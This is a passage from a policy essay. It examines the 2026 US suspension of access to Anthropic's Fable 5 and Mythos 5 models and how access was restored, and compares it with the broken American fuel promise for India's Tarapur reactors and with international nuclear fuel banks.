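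Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to restrict every foreigner (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

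It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

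The department could argue that access amounts to handing over the technology, because foreign labs could use that access for distillation. The Harvard essay answers this well with a comparison to software. When a company shares a program with a foreigner in the United States, the rules count the human-readable source code as an export but not the machine-readable version, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and considers the legal framework plausible on its face. He suggests that particular dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, but the letter covered the models as a whole.

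No court has settled the matter. The one customer known to have sued, Legion LegalTech, is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". In the complaint, which MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes, Legion asserted a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to its platform, though the model had been available for only three days. Legion sued the government rather than Anthropic and dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers' *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records.

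The ban's weak legal basis therefore did little to help customers, because the ban took effect on the first evening and ended before a judge could rule on it. Anthropic apologized to customers abroad, who, as the think tank CEPA points out, had received no warning or transition period.

### How access came back

Access returned in stages, with American organisations first.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
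|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | Anyone | Approved organisations, with talks continuing about further partners at home and abroad |

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The access parity that Leicht had seen in the shutdown ended that day for Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still asking the government to give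 its international partners access.

Lutnick withdrew the controls completely on 30 June. In return, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026; Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and the second condition could cover almost anything.

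Anthropic also committed to giving government evaluators earlier access to important new models, assigning staff to work beside them, and setting aside computing power for government research. These commitments strengthened its ties to Washington. It thanked users for their patience but did not offer them notice of, or compensation for, any future suspension.

Fable 5 came back on 1 July in a slightly worse form. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It succeeds more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and those requests then go to Opus 4.8. A partner with a contract for "Fable 5" would have had trouble arguing that the change was a breach.

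### Why the ban was short

Both sides wanted to settle quickly. Rozenshtein observed at the time that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the government a reason to compromise. Anthropic had just filed for a stock-market listing after investors valued it at $965 billion, and Bove suggests that an open fight with the administration could have spoiled the listing. So the fear of losing future business seems to have restrained both promisers, much as the model predicts.

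Because Anthropic could not tell foreign customers from Americans, the ban also took the models away from American banks and software companies, which had lawyers, lobbyists and representatives in Congress. This probably also helped foreign customers, since the American losses created pressure to end the ban that nobody had planned.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on nationality, in case other models face the same treatment. If labs and their corporate customers build such controls, the government could cut off foreigners in a future withdrawal while leaving nearly all Americans connected, and it would be under much less pressure to relent. An access promise might be safer if the lab never built the means to cut off only some users, although a partner would struggle to persuade Washington to accept that.

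European politicians called the episode proof of an American "kill switch". Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading it as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The record supports him, since the dispute was about one company's safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the episode on the lack of a standard process or proportionate remedy. A government with milder tools might have asked Anthropic to repair the classifier while the model stayed online.

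### "Trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days into the ban. Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations had talked to Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron pursued the same idea with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. By the end of the summit he expected progress on wider access to Mythos, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext.

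The leaders agreed on much less. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that their joint statement promised closer coordination and asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. RUSI judged that the meeting had produced nothing conclusive. The controls ended two weeks later because Anthropic and the Commerce Department had reached terms, and there is no public sign that the allies' requests sped this up.

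Meanwhile, the government was gaining influence over who could use other labs' models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Some observers had suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that punishment was not its only motive. It also means that a partner could not have protected itself by signing with a lab on better terms with the government.

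In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to decide which organisations would get the newest models (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases by private companies, and Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the White House calls participation voluntary. But the June ban had made the voluntary scheme hard to refuse. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

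Officials finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that no one outside the administration knew how a company became a trusted partner. Any foreign government that had accepted "trusted partner" status as its side of a bargain would have been relying on a term that Washington could redefine at will.

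### Britain's testers

Britain had better access than most allies. Leading labs had voluntarily let its AI Security Institute test their models before release. According to The Next Web, the institute nonetheless lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June while it was evaluating them.

In September the UK AI Security Institute was shut out again when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until American agencies had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and limited it to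 American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model.

This was a less visible way to restrict access than the June ban. No customer lost a service it was using, and the government needed no licence requirement. Anthropic said it was working with the government to bring in foreign partners "as quickly as possible". A partner that had been promised frontier access would have struggled to say when the promise was broken, even though the models it could use were no longer the best.

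The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its request. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the reversal.

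If the report is accurate, Britain recovered its access seventeen days after Politico's story. Unlike most partners, Britain had an institute whose testing is useful to the labs each time they build a new model, so in the model's terms, shutting it out imposes a recurring loss. This may explain why Britain regained access, but that is an inference, since the White House gave no public reason for changing its mind. The restored access was only for safety testing, and British companies and public services got no new right to use the models.

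### Who hedged

If the ban damaged trust, partners should have started preparing for another. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, believe partners did prepare. The day after the ban, the Chinese lab Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised that no border could restrict its use. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence.

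Graylin and Rosenwasser are probably right about the advertising but wrong if they mean the models, because nobody trains and releases a large model in one or two days. Z.ai and Rio must have had theirs nearly ready when the ban came. Sellers saw a chance to win customers, but that doesn't show how many they won. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models. That rise began in late 2024, before the ban, and reflects low prices as well as politics. OpenRouter's users are also developers who find it easy to switch.

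Most of the national projects that commentators linked to the ban also have earlier origins. RUSI mentions the European Commission's technological sovereignty package and a plan by BAE Systems, Thales UK and other companies to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Both were announced around the time of the ban, but drafting a package of European legislation takes many months, as does forming an industrial coalition. Chile's president had presented Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were already building on Qwen. The ban gave all these projects a better argument for funding, which may be its largest effect.

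The clearest change was in what officials and companies said. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help set the controls instead of having something "imposed" on them. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments were concluding that they would "build around" American technology they could not rely on. Cohere would profit if they did. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* predicts that if controls stay strict, buyers will go further and choose inferior products they can count on, because those are better than nothing.

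Governments' actions in the weeks after the ban began look more like continued dependence. The European Union joined Pax Silica during the ban, and on the day Fable 5 returned, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos. In the meantime, the Commission was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which the Commerce Department could restrict with the same kind of letter.

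## American fuel for India's Tarapur reactors

In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme in which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended this bargain to most countries, which renounced nuclear weapons and could expect help with nuclear energy in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through safeguards, which are inspections and records of nuclear material meant to reveal whether a country has diverted any to bombs.

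Some writers on AI have taken this bargain as a model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) analyses a race between a leading and a lagging country to build transformative AI. The leader could pay the laggard to stay out, but once it was far enough ahead it would have no reason to keep paying, so the laggard would refuse the deal. Sharing discoveries can work instead, because what the laggard learns keeps it close enough to start racing again if the leader reneges. When winning is worth a great deal, sharing works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

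Fuel protects the laggard less than knowledge does, because a reactor burns its fuel and then needs more. Access to a hosted AI model has the same drawback. India learned how much this matters through its Tarapur power station, north of Bombay, which depended on American uranium.

### The promise of 1963

The United States and India signed their thirty-year agreement in August 1963, before India had built the station. The United Nations' *Recueil des Traités* (1964) prints the text. Under Article II, the American Atomic Energy Commission "will sell" India, "as needed, all requirements" of enriched uranium for Tarapur. The only limit was 14,500 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, which matched the station's estimated needs.

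India accepted strict terms in return. It could run the station only on American uranium and material produced from it. It could store no more fuel than one full load plus whatever both governments thought necessary for continuous operation. It could reprocess the spent fuel (extract the plutonium) only if both governments agreed that safeguards would still work.

The two reactors were therefore a relationship-specific investment. They needed enriched uranium, which India could not make and had agreed not to buy elsewhere or stockpile in large amounts. But these restrictions applied only to Tarapur. India could still develop other nuclear facilities without inspection, so it gave up much less than a country that abandons its whole programme.

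India also wrote a reservation into the agreement, stating that it accepted safeguards on American equipment only because the station would use American fuel. This later supported its claim that its obligations would end if the fuel stopped.

### New conditions for an old contract

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, a liquid that helps sustain the chain reaction. None of the plutonium came from Tarapur, though the League of Conservation Voters' *1980 Scorecard Vote* (1980) wrongly said that India had made the bomb from earlier fuel shipments.

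India called the explosion peaceful and therefore consistent with its promises, although the United States had warned it four years earlier not to use American material in any nuclear explosive. Sarkar (2019) writes in *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* that by the summer of 1976 the Ford administration could no longer deny that India might have used American material in the explosion. The United States obtained an explicit commitment from India to use the Tarapur fuel only in the power station, and continued to supply it.

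In February 1978 the Senate voted 88 to 3 for a new nuclear export law, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress* (1978). The U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* let a country without recognised nuclear weapons continue to receive American nuclear fuel only if it accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The law also required the government to renegotiate most of its 22 existing cooperation agreements, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)*. India refused to open its other facilities to inspection unless every country, including those with nuclear weapons, did the same.

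This had the form of a hold-up, though Congress wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons rather than to make money. Congress also promised that America would be a reliable supplier, but only to countries "which adhere to effective non-proliferation policies", so a customer could lose its claim to reliable supply without changing anything it did.

The Act gave existing customers a grace period. The new condition applied to licence applications filed after 10 September 1979, and to earlier ones if the first export "would occur" after 10 March 1980. An American company applied for two Tarapur licences, each for about a year's fuel, in September 1978 and August 1979, before the filing deadline. But American officials had not approved either by March 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that issues export licences, treated the March date as absolute. The State Department's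 lawyers disagreed, arguing that India should not lose its fuel because of delays that were entirely the American government's fault.

### Saved by two votes

President Carter told Congress that his administration considered the exports lawful, and he authorised them by executive order in June 1980. Congress could block them only if both houses voted against them within sixty days of session.

President Carter's deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, defended the decision at hearings of the U.S. Senate (1980). He argued that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation as a supplier and its relations with India just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ford's White House had argued similarly, in a letter held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, that the United States would lack the leverage to get other countries to accept stricter rules if it wasn't reliable.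 Senator John Glenn was more worried that if India got its fuel, it would be extremely difficult to refuse anyone else. A government that has promised fuel to one country and threatened to withhold it from others can't always protect both its reputation for keeping promises and its reputation for carrying out threats.

India also held a kind of hostage in Tarapur's spent fuel. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the senators that the fuel contained over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and that India claimed the right to use it freely if the supply stopped. He called this blackmail. He also saw a weakness in giving in, because India said it would have the same freedom in 1993 anyway, when the agreement expired. Christopher nevertheless gave the risk of losing control over the spent fuel as a reason to continue the supply, so the hostage seems to have helped India, at least for a while.

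On 18 September the House voted 298 to 97 against the sale. Six days later the Senate allowed it by 48 votes to 46. Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to a New York Times report quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*.

So a president who wanted to keep a promise made in 1963 had to overrule a regulator and then win a close vote to supply two years' fuel. Later shipments would have needed a waiver that Congress could review every year. If supply had an 80% chance of surviving each review, which seems generous after a two-vote win, its chance of surviving all thirteen years to 1993 would have been under 6%. In June 2026 the American executive cut off AI access against a lab's wishes, but at Tarapur the legislature overrode the executive. A partner that trusts the officials who sign its agreement therefore still faces the risk that a later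 law will cut off its access.

### France takes over

Only one of the two shipments arrived, around the end of 1980. NZPA's *U.S. ‘has cut Indian N-link’* relayed an Indian newspaper's report that the Reagan administration had told India in April 1981 that it would end the 1963 agreement unilaterally. The administration never formally did so, and in July 1982 it proposed that France supply the uranium instead of the United States, with the rest of the agreement intact.

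The change took months more to settle. France had no objection to India's reprocessing the fuel, but it seemed to want safeguards to continue after 1993, which India rejected. The foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, explained the dispute that October to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament (*Oral Answers to Questions*, 1982). French fuel arrived in May 1983, about two and a half years after the last American shipment.

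Tarapur had been short of fuel long before that. According to the State Department, it was running at reduced capacity in September 1978 because earlier shipments had come late, although local demand for electricity exceeded its full output. A member of the Rajya Sabha said in October 1982 that it was working at 40 to 50% of capacity. That figure is plausible, since stretching one year's fuel over two and a half years would give 40%, though technical faults may have caused some of the lost output. *Making A Mess*, an Indian editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, partly blamed the urgent need for fuel for what it considered a hasty deal with Washington.

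India's alternatives were weaker than they had looked. In 1980 the State Department warned Congress that the Soviet Union had already offered to supply Tarapur, but when asked in 1982 whether Soviet uranium was coming, Rao said it was not. France supplied the fuel instead, which limited the damage, but it did so at America's request. The arrangement suited Washington because it kept the safeguards in place.

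The parts problem lasted longer. In July 1983 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, promised to supply safety-related components if India could not find them elsewhere, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983). Nine senators responded the next month with *Senate Resolution 198* (1983), which again cited India's refusal to accept full safeguards.

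Tarapur could make its fuel last longer by running at lower power, which a customer cut off from a hosted model could not do. Enriched uranium is also much the same whoever makes it, whereas one AI model is rarely a perfect substitute for another, and India had its own plant for turning enriched uranium into reactor fuel.

### Whose breach?

Rao argued that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement, and that the United States therefore owed India fuel until 1993. The agreement's text supports his argument. Article V made equipment exports subject to both countries' laws and licensing rules but expressly excluded nuclear fuel, and the fuel article contained no such condition. The State Department told the Senate in 1980 that India had not reprocessed the fuel and had met its other obligations under the agreement.

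The American case rests on what India said it would do later. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), a legal brief by an American group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, argued that India had no right to use the plutonium for weapons after 1993. It argued that India was already in breach because it had claimed that right in advance, so the United States could suspend deliveries through France. The argument may be legally sound, but it does not explain why American deliveries had stopped. The Christian Science Monitor's *US, India mend diplomatic fences* reported in 1982 that American law barred them because India would not accept full safeguards.

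India therefore has the better case on the contract. American senators had a reasonable political complaint, since India had used American heavy water in making a bomb, but the United States had supplied that material under a separate arrangement. American courts will apply a new statute even if it conflicts with an older international agreement, but under international law a country cannot use its own statutes as an excuse for breaking an agreement. The 1963 agreement named no arbitrator to settle the dispute.

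Neither government wanted to declare the agreement over. Rao said parts of it benefited India, and he resisted calls in parliament to abandon it. Keeping it in force also preserved the safeguards, which Washington most wanted to save.

### The second promise

India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, but in July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek full civil nuclear trade with it. In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under permanent safeguards, while keeping its weapons. The terms in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) differ greatly from those of 1963.

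| | 1963 agreement | 2007 text |
|---|---|---|
| American fuel | The United States "will sell" all that Tarapur requires | A general "commitment to the reliable supply of fuel", with no quantity |
| Other sellers | India may use only American fuel at Tarapur | India is to have access to firms in several countries |
| Stocks | One full load, plus what both governments think necessary | American support for a reserve to cover disruptions over the reactors' lifetime |
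| Domestic law | Qualifies the sale of equipment, but not of fuel | Qualifies the whole agreement |
| If supply fails | No remedy | The two governments convene friendly suppliers, and India may take "corrective measures" |
| Ending it early | America may suspend or terminate if India breaks the safeguards or peaceful-use terms and does not put things right | Either side may terminate on a year's notice, or stop cooperating sooner if consultations fail |
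| If America takes material back | Payment at American domestic prices in one case, unspecified in another | Market value, plus the costs of removal |
| After it ends | The two sides disagree about safeguards | Safeguards continue while the material remains in India |

The 2007 text is the weaker of the two promises of American uranium. The United States would "support" an Indian fuel reserve, "join India in seeking to negotiate" a supply agreement with the IAEA, and help convene countries such as Russia, France and Britain if supply failed. None of this obliged the United States to deliver any fuel. When Bush sent the agreement to Congress in September 2008, he described the fuel assurances as political commitments that the agreement did not make legally binding.

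But India had learned not to rely on a single seller's promise. A reserve, which the 1963 limit on stocks had made difficult to build, would give it time to find another supplier, and access to several sellers would give it alternatives. The agreement also required the United States to consult India, consider the effect on India's electricity supply and pay compensation before using the American right to demand material back. In deciding whether to end cooperation, both sides would consider whether the events that raised the question resulted from a changed security environment or from similar actions by other states. India could therefore argue against ending cooperation if it tested another weapon after Pakistan or China did.

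The "corrective measures" look like a new version of the leverage that spent fuel gave India. India got the phrase into its safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 2008, but the 2007 text did not define it, so India could hint that it would take reactors out of safeguards if fuel supplies stopped.

The Americans had also learned from Tarapur, and they closed the gap that had opened over 1993 by making safeguards outlast the agreement. The clause on what survives termination covers the permanent safeguards and the corrective measures, but not the American assurances about fuel or the promise to support a reserve. Another clause protects India's rights under those assurances if cooperation ends, though it is unclear what rights a promise of support gives India. The United States also gave India advance consent to reprocess American fuel, but only in a new facility under safeguards and subject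 to suspension. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, complained that the suspension provision repeated the American power that had left Tarapur "high and dry".

### What Congress added

This time, Congress set its conditions before the agreement took effect. The Hyde Act of December 2006 allowed the president to exempt India from the rule on full safeguards, but the exemption would lapse if India tested another weapon. Under the Act, any fuel reserve should be "commensurate with reasonable reactor operating requirements", which could mean less than the lifetime supply India wanted.

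Another part of the Hyde Act nearly contradicted the 2007 agreement, which committed the United States to helping India find other suppliers after a disruption. Under the Act, if American law ended exports to India, American policy would be to discourage other countries from supplying it. A president could perhaps reconcile the two by helping India after a strike or a shortage and discouraging other suppliers after a nuclear test, but a test was the most likely reason for an American cutoff.

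Bush said in 2006 that he would treat such policy statements as advisory. Congress repeated both points in the 2008 law that approved the agreement. The House passed that law by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* notes that Bush expressed no disagreement with the law when he signed it. Congressional approval gave the second promise stronger political backing than executive support alone, but a later Congress could still change the law.

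India's most valuable gain was an exemption that Congress could not repeal. In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States had created with other exporting countries in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, exempted India from some of its export rules. The group works by consensus, so the United States could not withdraw the exemption alone. The exemption was close to the up-front payment in the worked model because it opened the market to India before the agreement with the United States entered into force.

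France signed a nuclear agreement with India on 30 September 2008, ten days before the United States did. By March 2012 the French company Areva had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium, and Russia was building two reactors at Kudankulam. By June 2012 American companies had still not begun nuclear trade with India, partly because an Indian law made reactor suppliers liable for accidents. If Congress had changed its mind again then, it would have had no American fuel deliveries to stop.

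## Nuclear fuel banks

India responded to Tarapur by seeking a fuel reserve of its own. A fuel bank is a reserve shared by many countries, any of which can draw on it if its normal supply is cut for political reasons. Diplomats discussed the idea for decades without building one. Governments, companies and non-governmental organisations made about a dozen proposals between 2005 and 2007, at the urging of Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA (Yudin, 2011, *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*).

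The proposals were mostly about enrichment. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, in which up to 5% of the atoms are uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in nature. A plant that makes this fuel can make bomb material after fairly small modifications. A country may want such a plant only to protect itself against a cutoff, but its neighbours can't be sure of that. Supporters of fuel banks hoped that countries with an assured supply would decide not to build enrichment plants.

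Fuel banks insure a country only against a cutoff in supply, and not against every cutoff. Yudin explains that most of the proposed schemes would respond only if supply stopped for reasons unrelated to weapons proliferation, commerce or technical trouble. A country that breaks its safeguards agreement or can't pay its bills is not covered. A fuel bank also doesn't protect a country from a supplier that raises its prices, since the country pays at least the market price for what it withdraws.

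### A withdrawal in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns the newest bank, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor once or to refuel it three times, since operators replace only part of the fuel each time.

The bank took thirteen years to set up. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if others gave $100 million and the IAEA approved the plan. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* lists the main contributions: $50 million from the United States, $32 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors approved the bank in December 2010 and the Kazakh site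 in 2015. The uranium arrived in October and December 2019. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that the original pledges of $150 million were meant to cover all the bank's costs until 2036.

If a political dispute stops uranium deliveries to a country, the country must first try to buy elsewhere, because the bank is a last resort. The IAEA will consider a request only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a power station and the country can't get uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means. These two requirements make up the release condition, which determines when a country is entitled to draw on the reserve.

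The country must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA must have concluded in its most recent annual safeguards report that the country has not diverted any declared material, and the IAEA's Board must not be considering any safeguards problem there.

The IAEA's director general decides whether the country meets these criteria and keeps the Board informed. The country then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank before the uranium leaves. In a shortage it would pay shortage prices, so the bill could be large and hard to predict. The IAEA estimated that Russia's similarly sized reserve at Angarsk was worth roughly $250 million in March 2010. The reserve was worth more than $300 million when it opened that December, according to the IAEA's *Russia Inaugurates World's First Low Enriched Uranium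 Reserve*.

The plant then prepares the cylinders and sends them by train to a factory that can make the uranium into fuel. The route crosses other countries, and the IAEA has transit agreements with Russia and China. Jawerth reports that the first delivery to the bank took more than four weeks, travelling by truck to a French port, ship to Russia and train to Kazakhstan. A withdrawal could follow the same route in reverse. The country may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and it needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on.

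The IAEA would use the country's payment to buy replacement uranium, which might be difficult in a widespread crisis. *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, cites an estimate that four companies have more than 99% of the world's enrichment capacity. One of them, a Russian company, has about 40%.

### Who could stop a release

Russia opened the Angarsk reserve in December 2010, and the United States began accepting requests for fuel from its own, the American Assured Fuel Supply, in 2011. Britain proposed a cheaper scheme, the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, which relies on a promise from the supplier's government rather than a stockpile.

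| | IAEA bank | Angarsk reserve | American Assured Fuel Supply | British assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | IAEA | Russia | US Department of Energy | No stockpile |
| Location | Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan | Angarsk, Siberia | Columbia, South Carolina | The supplier's usual plants |
| Uranium | 90 tonnes | About 81 tonnes | About 230 tonnes planned | None set aside |
| Who approves a release | IAEA director general | IAEA director general | US energy secretary | Supplier's government, by issuing an export licence in advance |
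| Who else could block it | The IAEA Board, by taking up a safeguards problem; transit countries | The IAEA Board in the same way; Russia, by breaking its agreement | State Department; Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The IAEA, if it can't confirm that the buyer is eligible |
| Ever used | No requests, according to the plant | No known withdrawal | Unclear | No known agreement |

The fuel bank at Angarsk holds 81 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill roughly one large reactor. Most descriptions give its size as 120 tonnes, which is the weight of the uranium hexafluoride, the compound in which the industry stores and enriches uranium. About a third of that weight is fluorine. Harvey's 2011 NTI report, *From Theory to Reality*, puts the reserve at two full loads, which looks too high.

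At Angarsk, the director general decides on a release and Russia hands over the uranium. Russia pays for the reserve and guaranteed the export licences in advance. The guarantee is a real concession, because the United States withheld such a licence from Tarapur. But the uranium is still on Russian territory, and a country that Russia had cut off would have to trust Russia to keep a second promise after it had broken the first. Moving the uranium to Kazakhstan helps only partly, because Russia enriched the uranium in nearly half of the cylinders there and one of the main routes out crosses Russian territory.

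The American reserve gives a foreign buyer the least protection, and would be of little use to a country in a dispute with Washington. Under the rules in the Federal Register (2011), a foreign power company must apply through an American supplier and show that it can't get fuel on the market. The energy secretary decides, but only after the State Department agrees and the Commerce and Defense departments give their views. The exporter also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to license the Tarapur shipments in 1980. Applicants must disclose any unresolved safeguards issues between the buyer's country and the IAEA, according to the Federal Register (2013).

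The purpose of the American reserve has also changed. In 2005 the energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, set aside 17.4 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium to be diluted into reactor fuel, as a reserve for foreign countries with good non-proliferation records. Congress then asked for American companies to have access too. In 2023 Congress merged the reserve with a domestic one, under a law that is mainly about reviving American uranium production. Foreign buyers can still apply, on whatever terms the energy secretary considers reasonable. Congress could make these changes without breaking a promise because the reserve had only ever been a policy.

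The British scheme tries to remove the political decision. The supplier's government, the buyer's government and the IAEA sign an agreement alongside the commercial contract, with the export licence attached. The supplier's government promises not to revoke the licence while the buyer meets its safeguards obligations. The IAEA's *Nuclear fuel assurance* describes a stand-by version in which a second supplier agrees to take over if the first cannot deliver for political reasons, and neither version costs much.

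The model agreement reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) has wide exceptions. The government promises not to interfere "so far as it is able", and may suspend the licence where its "published export licensing standards" require it. According to a footnote, these standards include domestic legislation, and the text does not limit them to laws in force at signing. The American law that stopped Tarapur's fuel would probably have fallen under this exception. The assurance also lasts no more than three years, and the parties must settle disputes by negotiation unless they agree on another method.

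Harvey accepts that no court could punish a supplier that broke the agreement. He argues that the IAEA's involvement would still help, because a government that refused to supply a country that held a clean certificate could be accused of acting for political reasons. In the worked model's terms, the certificate makes a breach easier to detect and perhaps more damaging to the supplier's reputation, but it isn't a hostage, because the supplier has deposited nothing that it would lose.

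### What developing countries objected to

Many developing countries suspected that the banks would divide the world into countries allowed to enrich uranium and countries that had to buy fuel from them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already distinguishes between countries that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, and Yudin reports a fear that the banks would add a second layer of discrimination. Critics also expected the suppliers to form a cartel. At a treaty conference in 2010, the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than 100 mostly developing countries, rejected attempts to use the supposed sensitivity of peaceful nuclear activities as a reason to discourage them.

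They had grounds for suspicion. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, some early supporters wanted countries to give up enrichment before using a bank. Non-aligned countries held 14 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board, and the requirement was dropped. The text the Board approved for Angarsk states that countries' rights, including the right to build their own enrichment plants, "shall remain intact". Even a country that already enriches uranium can apply to either bank.

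This answers the objection, but it also means the donors get no commitment in return. A country can accept the insurance and build an enrichment plant anyway. The original proposal was a trade in which the country gave up a capability for a promise of supply, and the final version is closer to a gift that its donors hope will change behaviour. Harvey thinks this was sensible, since the aim was to make countries comfortable relying on the market, and antagonising them would not have done that.

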